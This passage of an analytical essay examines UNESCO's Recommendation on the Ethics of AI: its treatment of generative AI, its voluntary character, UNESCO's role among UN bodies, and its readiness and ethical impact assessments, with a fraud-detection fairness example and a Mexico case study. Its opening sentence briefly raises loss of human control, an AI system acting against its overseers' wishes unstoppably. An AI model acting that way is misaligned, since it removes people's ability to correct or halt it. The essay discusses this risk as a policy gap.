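Her essay also does not discuss loss of human control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. One can take this risk seriously without believing that machines are conscious. The Recommendation barely covers it either. Paragraph 36 treats handing over control as a human choice, which seems to assume that people could take it back. Paragraph 64 is more useful because it calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety and for research on safety risks. At the Geneva session, it was Kanai who brought up general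 AI. He recalled that people at AI governance meetings ten years earlier did not take the idea seriously, and said it now seemed possible.

### Whether the text anticipated generative AI

Feinholz claims that the Recommendation anticipated generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and that this kept its principles from becoming obsolete when ChatGPT appeared a year later. The text offers a fair amount of support for her view, although it doesn't use the term "generative AI". Paragraph 113 deals with "automated content generation", and paragraph 125 with chatbots, companion robots and the use of AI to manipulate people's cognitive biases. Paragraph 99 advises governments to study whether intellectual property law should protect works made with AI, and how AI affects the owners of works that developers use for training. Courts in several countries have since faced both questions.

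"Anticipated" is still generous, because an early form of the technology existed while the experts were drafting. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could already write fluent text, in June 2020, though few members of the public had tried it. Feinholz herself cites GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to illustrate how much data AI uses, but that figure is the size of the model, not of its training data.

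The Recommendation's test of proportionality is harder to apply to generative models, because it measures a system against its aim and these models have no single purpose. A 2023 workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) discussed this problem, and its report, *Generative AI systems facing UNESCO AI Ethics Recommendation* (2023), describes the underlying "foundation models" as general-purpose systems. A developer cannot show that a model is proportionate to its aim if customers will choose the aims later. Each customer could apply the test instead, but then the company that trained the model, and knows most about it, has less to justify. According to the IGF transcript, UNESCO had already published a report applying the Recommendation to ChatGPT by the time of the workshop. The need for such a report suggests that the text required some interpretation to cover generative models.

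### Voluntary and general

The obvious objection to the Recommendation is that nobody has to follow it. Morandín-Ahuerma (2023), in *Diez recomendaciones de la UNESCO sobre ética de la inteligencia artificial*, points out that it only makes proposals, and regrets that countries outside the agreement do not feel bound by it. The complaint about outside countries is legally weak, because the text does not bind UNESCO's members either. But it mattered in practice in early 2023, when the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member.

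Others find the text too general. Chaichana Mitrpant, who heads Thailand's agency for electronic transactions, told Feinholz's panel that the framework was very clear and gave "almost instruction of what to do", but his agency still had difficulty applying it to Thai conditions.

Feinholz treats both features as strengths. In her opening remarks, as Digital Watch recorded them, she said that UNESCO's non-binding texts deal with the ethical issues behind technologies, which change more slowly than the technologies themselves, and that states can adapt these texts to their own needs. She also said that UNESCO's experience does not match people's belief that nobody will comply without a convention.

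She gave no example of compliance. Her reasons explain why a text might last and why governments would accept it. These are advantages, since a treaty on the same subjects would probably have taken much longer and attracted fewer states. But her reasons do not explain why a government or company would follow advice that is against its interests.

Mira Wolf-Bauwens, a philosopher on the same panel, had seen how this can go wrong. She spent a year at IBM interviewing colleagues who worked on quantum computers about their motives. All of them talked about problems that ordinary computers cannot solve, such as finding better materials for carbon capture, and people told her they did not want to oversell the machines. She later heard the same people tell clients at conferences that the machines could solve their problems now. She said she had not worked out how to make ethics profitable. This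 is one person's recollection of one company, and it does not concern AI. But voluntary standards depend on goodwill, and she described the need to sell overriding it.

### UNESCO among other global bodies

Feinholz presents UNESCO as the right global forum because of its purpose and its membership. She writes that states created it in 1945 to make ethics the guiding principle of scientific and technological progress. This overstates the role of ethics in its founding. Its founders wanted peace through cooperation in education, science and culture, as she said in Geneva, and the bioethics programme began almost fifty years later. Membership is the better argument, since nearly every state belongs. Even so, paragraph 1 limits the Recommendation to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", and none of its policy areas deals with weapons.

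In the Blavatnik School of Government's *When cultural heritage is restored, it becomes a bridge*, the president of UNESCO's 42nd General Conference called the Recommendation "still the only global standard-setting instrument of its kind". The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024, and that September the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. The resolution is much shorter than UNESCO's text, and the treaty has far fewer signatories. The claim is therefore reasonable if "of its kind" means a detailed ethical standard with worldwide backing, but UNESCO is no longer the only body setting global rules on AI.

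In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two more bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Dialogue as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Neither body can make binding rules. According to a United Nations transcript, the first Dialogue had a group of sessions on the social, economic, cultural, ethical, linguistic and technical aspects of AI, which include much of what UNESCO works on. Officials from the UN's environment and industrial development agencies were to lead one afternoon of these sessions. Paragraph 137 of the Recommendation names UNESCO as the principal UN agency for promoting the Recommendation itself, a smaller role than leading the UN's work on AI.

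In *Review of management and administration*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Goitsemang (2026) found that UNESCO had no central system for tracking decisions and that this weakened accountability. The finding concerns the whole organisation, not the AI programme. But UNESCO can follow up the Recommendation only by asking governments to report, which makes good records important.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, then announced two years later that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. This changes little legally, but it weakens Feinholz's argument from membership, because UNESCO will have less standing to ask the American government what it has done about the companies that build most of the leading models.

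## How countries and organisations apply the Recommendation

In her September 2021 slides, Feinholz announced a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems. She called the first a "readiness benchmarking methodology", which suggests a comparison between states. UNESCO launched it in Prague in December 2022 as the Readiness Assessment Methodology. Its manual, *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (UNESCO, 2023), states that the aim is not to rank countries.

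UNESCO's secretariat wrote the readiness assessment with advice from more than 20 outside experts. Gabriela Ramos, then Feinholz's superior, signed the forewords to both manuals. The ethical impact assessment's reference number contains the letters BIO, as does that of the staff's 2020 working paper, so Feinholz's section very probably managed at least that tool. Her only documented contributions are announcing the tools and later describing them in her essay.

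### Assessing a country

A government can ask for a readiness assessment, or UNESCO can propose one after consulting its local offices. Either way the government has to agree, which is roughly what Russia wanted in 2021. UNESCO then looks for senior political support and sets up a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out most of the assessment. The manual covers five dimensions and a few general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them for a public service.

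- **Legal.** Does the national AI strategy have a budget? Can courts or regulators ask how an AI system works?
- **Social and cultural.** How large is the gap between men and women in internet use? Is there enough online material to train AI in the country's indigenous languages?
- **Scientific and educational.** How many publications on AI ethics does the country produce per head? Do teachers get training in the subject?
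- **Economic.** What share of job advertisements ask for AI skills? Is there a plan for workers who lose their jobs to automation?
- **Technical.** How many people have electricity? How far away is the nearest data centre?

The questions about strategies and laws are the most useful because they cover more than whether a document exists. For nearly every law, the team has to find out whether anyone has checked that it works. Some of the statistics are less helpful. One is the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" (the top rank on a data science competition website) per head, which could double in a small country if one person moved there.

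The team presents a draft at a workshop. UNESCO then publishes the final country report, which includes a roadmap of suggested reforms, on its online observatory. A government can ask for another assessment later to see what has changed.

Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's AI readiness assessment. A Chilean consultancy hired by UNESCO did the work in under a year, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of the Latin American AI index. India's report came out in February 2026 after consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

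The results can be specific. UNESCO (2025), in a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, reports that farming tools in Senegal trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. Most of Kenya's nine data centres were in Nairobi. A government could act on either finding, though it may well have already known about the data centres.

### Assessing an AI system

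The ethical impact assessment is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) tells officials to start it while they are designing the project, use the answers when choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and return to the form regularly once the system is running. Feinholz had called for similar scrutiny throughout a system's life.

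The tool begins with scoping questions. Officials describe the system and its purpose, name the people responsible and plan how to consult those it will affect. They also check that it is not for social scoring or mass surveillance, and say whether they considered ways to reach the same goal without an algorithm. This last question reflects Feinholz's view that AI should be a last resort but does not enforce it, since an official can answer that the alternatives were slower and still proceed.

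The longer part goes through the Recommendation's principles under seven headings, from safety to public awareness. Under each heading, the team describes its safeguards, then lists possible benefits and harms. It grades each harm by its severity, likelihood and duration, whom it affects, and how easily it could be repaired. The team also has to say which extreme cases would justify switching the system off at once.

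Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a tool that flags claims for possible fraud. The tool flags 4% of honest claimants born in the country and 8% of those born abroad. If one honest claimant in ten was born abroad, the rate for all honest claimants is 4.4%, and a supplier who quotes only that figure hides the difference between the two groups.

Question 6.2.1.1 is whether anyone has tested the algorithm with different groups, and the next is about any difference in "accuracy rate (or any other performance metric used)". These invented figures, for 1,000 claimants in each group, show how much the choice of metric matters.

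| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 950 | 950 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 38 (4%) | 76 (8%) |
| Fraudulent claimants | 50 | 50 |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 38 | 0 |
| Total errors | 76 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups because it misses most of the fraud in one and none in the other. A supplier who measures only accuracy could truthfully report no difference between the groups, even though honest people born abroad are twice as likely to be suspected.

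A later question, 6.2.3.2, asks which technical definition of fairness the system is meant to satisfy and gives "equal opportunity" as one example. Here, that would mean honest claimants in both groups have the same chance of being cleared. Their actual chances are 96% and 92%, so a team that chose this definition would find the gap, though it might not with another definition.

The office also needs to know where its claimants were born. Question 8.2.1.6, on privacy, asks whether each type of data is necessary, and an office could reasonably leave out place of birth. It would then do well on privacy but could not answer the question about groups. One solution is to collect place of birth only for a test sample, but the team has to think of that itself.

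Other questions deal with what happens after a flag. Question 9.2.4 covers whether the system can make a decision that affects people, and whether a human reviews that decision before it takes effect. This is probably the most important question for a claimant, since a flag that sends a file to a caseworker does much less harm than one that stops a payment. The questions under 10.2.4 cover who handles complaints, how long a correction takes and whether people can appeal. Someone living on benefits could lose their home while waiting six months for an appeal.

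The assessment cannot force the supplier to reveal its test results or the office to fix the gap, and it sets no failing score for projects. UNESCO lets buyers decide how to divide the work, and only encourages governments to publish the completed form. The assessment is most likely to be enforceable through the contract. UNESCO suggests sending the questions to bidders and writing requirements into the agreement, so the office could refuse to pay until the error rates are close enough. A government could also make the assessment compulsory by law.

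### Mexico

Mexico, Feinholz's country, started early on AI policy. The government began work on a national strategy in 2018, and a coalition called IA2030.mx later drew up an agenda with contributions from more than 400 people, but the effort then stalled. In April 2023 a new group, the National AI Alliance (ANIA), presented itself in the Senate, and that June it asked UNESCO for help with a readiness assessment. Senator Alejandra Lagunes led the alliance's work on the assessment.

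An alliance based around the legislature requested the assessment, but most of the resulting advice was for the executive. Centro-i, a Mexican research group, carried it out under Elena Estavillo. The group held 18 round tables on six themes with legislators, federal and state officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. More than 250 people and organisations contributed.

UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), the resulting report, found that Mexico had no AI strategy, no authority in charge of AI and no AI item in the federal budget. Mexico had ranked above 13 other OECD members in a 2017 index of how ready governments were for AI, but by 2023 all 13 had overtaken it. It scored 8.33 out of 100 on the strategy indicator of the Latin American index for 2023, against a regional average of 35.41.

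Mexico's main strengths were in law and statistics. It ranked second among 138 countries for its legal right to public information, although open government was weak in practice. The report largely credited INAI, an independent authority, for privacy and access to information.

Its 24 main recommendations follow four steps in order:

1. map the people and organisations involved in AI and how they affect each other,
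2. find out which existing laws apply and fill the gaps,
3. compare possible institutions and set up a way of governing AI that includes groups outside government, and
4. issue a national strategy.

Seventeen of the 24 belong to the last step, including a policy for changes in the labour market and training on bias for everyone involved in AI. The report also advised Mexico to consider banning some high-risk systems, as the European Union had done.

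Mexico held elections in 2024. The Senate's term ended in August, and President Claudia Sheinbaum took office in October. In December a constitutional reform abolished INAI and the independent telecommunications regulator, which the report had suggested could oversee AI. A government ministry took over data protection. Within months, Mexico had lost one of its main strengths in the assessment, and UNESCO's advice gave nobody a way to prevent it.

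The new government also created a digital agency and a science ministry. A new president reorganising the government is a simpler explanation for these than Mexico's assessment, although Ramos lists both under the assessment's heading in *Incentivos para la Inteligencia Artificial del bien común*, slides from her campaign to lead UNESCO. None of the 24 recommendations was to create a science ministry, and the advice on institutions was to compare several options before choosing one.

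In September 2026 Mexico's government presented a National AI Plan that combines ethical regulation, training and control over infrastructure, according to Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Two days later, Salazar's *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026) noted that the plan took up the "Chapultepec principles", which the government had presented some months before, and stressed the potential of a planned supercomputer, Coatlicue.

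These topics overlap with UNESCO's advice, but that is weak evidence of influence, because almost anyone advising Mexico would have recommended a strategy, and Mexicans had been doing so since 2018. A citation of the report in the plan would be stronger evidence, as would a measure that few others had proposed, such as the map of the AI sector. The assessment may still have helped in less visible ways, such as by bringing together people who later advised the government.

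Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) criticised Mexico's first national AI strategy as late and said it promised more than it scheduled. Mexico ranked eighth of 18 countries in the 2025 Latin American index, a little above average and far behind Chile, but that ranking predates the strategy and cannot show its effect. Specialists cited in Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* (2026) complain that government efforts are scattered and that bills in Congress have not resulted in a policy. UNESCO's report had similarly warned that adding the words "artificial intelligence" to existing laws would not necessarily improve them.

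Uribe (2026) writes in *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* that Sheinbaum has called for a public debate on AI with experts and citizens, and opposes banning its use in Mexico. The report only raised the possibility of banning particular systems, so her position does not contradict it.

### How far the assessments have spread

In its latest count, from November 2025, UNESCO reported that the readiness assessment was under way in more than 70 countries. That figure includes countries that have barely begun, so fewer must have finished their reports. It is still more than a third of the states that adopted the Recommendation, which is a lot for a voluntary exercise.

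Outside funders have paid for much of this work. UNESCO's paper lists Japan as funding projects in 24 countries, the European Commission in 18, and the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, in 15. That makes 57 countries if none overlap. Many governments have therefore agreed to an assessment that cost them little, which is a weaker sign of commitment than paying for one or acting on the results.

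UNESCO can send specialists to countries through its AI Ethics Experts without Borders network, and its online observatory collects country reports and examples of good practice. A third source of support is a network of national authorities that supervise AI, where a regulator with a small staff could learn from a larger one. By Ramos's figures, fewer than a quarter of the assessed countries have enough capacity to oversee complex AI systems. The expert network seems the most likely of the three to change something directly, because a ministry that has just received a long list of recommendations usually lacks people to carry them out.

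UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI is the most public part of the programme. Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said there that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI (杨, 2026, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*). Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, wanted common principles with policies adapted to each country's priorities and culture.

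Under the Recommendation, governments should put human rights ahead of local custom, but a government can host a forum without showing that it does so. The forums are useful for meeting people and comparing methods, but attendance is little evidence of what a government does at home.

### Where application fails

A country can complete an assessment and then do nothing. This should be fairly easy to detect, since each report ends with recommendations that a journalist or researcher can check a few years later. A second assessment would be better, because it would cover the same questions again. UNESCO's manual allows for one but does not set a date. Some of the McGovern Foundation's money now funds follow-up and a comparison of the finished reports.

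The answers can also be unreliable, because ministry officials sit on the national team and have an interest in making their own policies look good. An outside consultant and published statistics reduce this risk, and the harsh tone of UNESCO's Mexican report suggests that they can work. But the findings still depend heavily on the choice of source. On the gap between men and women in internet access, the Mexican report cites a national survey that found a difference of 1.2 percentage points in use, and an international index that used a stricter idea of access and put the gap at 20.8. The summary mentions only the larger figure.

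The same report also contains a plain mistake. It lists 36 certified data centres in Mexico, or 0.28 per million people, then gives 0.28 again for a total of 166 centres, when the correct figure is about 1.3. The mistake does not affect the recommendations, but someone checking the draft should have noticed it.

It is harder to tell whether anyone uses the ethical impact assessment. The European Commission is funding trials of both tools in 18 countries, but a trial is not routine use. Publication is optional, so outsiders cannot tell whether an office that has published no assessment has completed one. Tender documents would be a good place to look, because if governments are using the tool as UNESCO intended, its questions should appear in what they send to bidders.

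UNESCO's evidence of success consists mostly of its own counts and descriptions. Its 2025 paper mentions repeated evaluation of the assessment process and peer review at that year's forum, which UNESCO organised. Both could improve the method, but neither is independent or shows what governments would have done without an assessment. An outside evaluator could compare countries that had an assessment with similar ones that did not, and see which later adopted laws, budgets or complaint procedures. The comparison would be imperfect, because governments that volunteer are probably already more interested in AI policy. Ramos reports that only 30% of the assessed countries have fully implemented a coordinated national AI strategy. That could mean that the assessments achieve little or that UNESCO is working in the countries that most need help, and repeating the assessments would help to show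 which.
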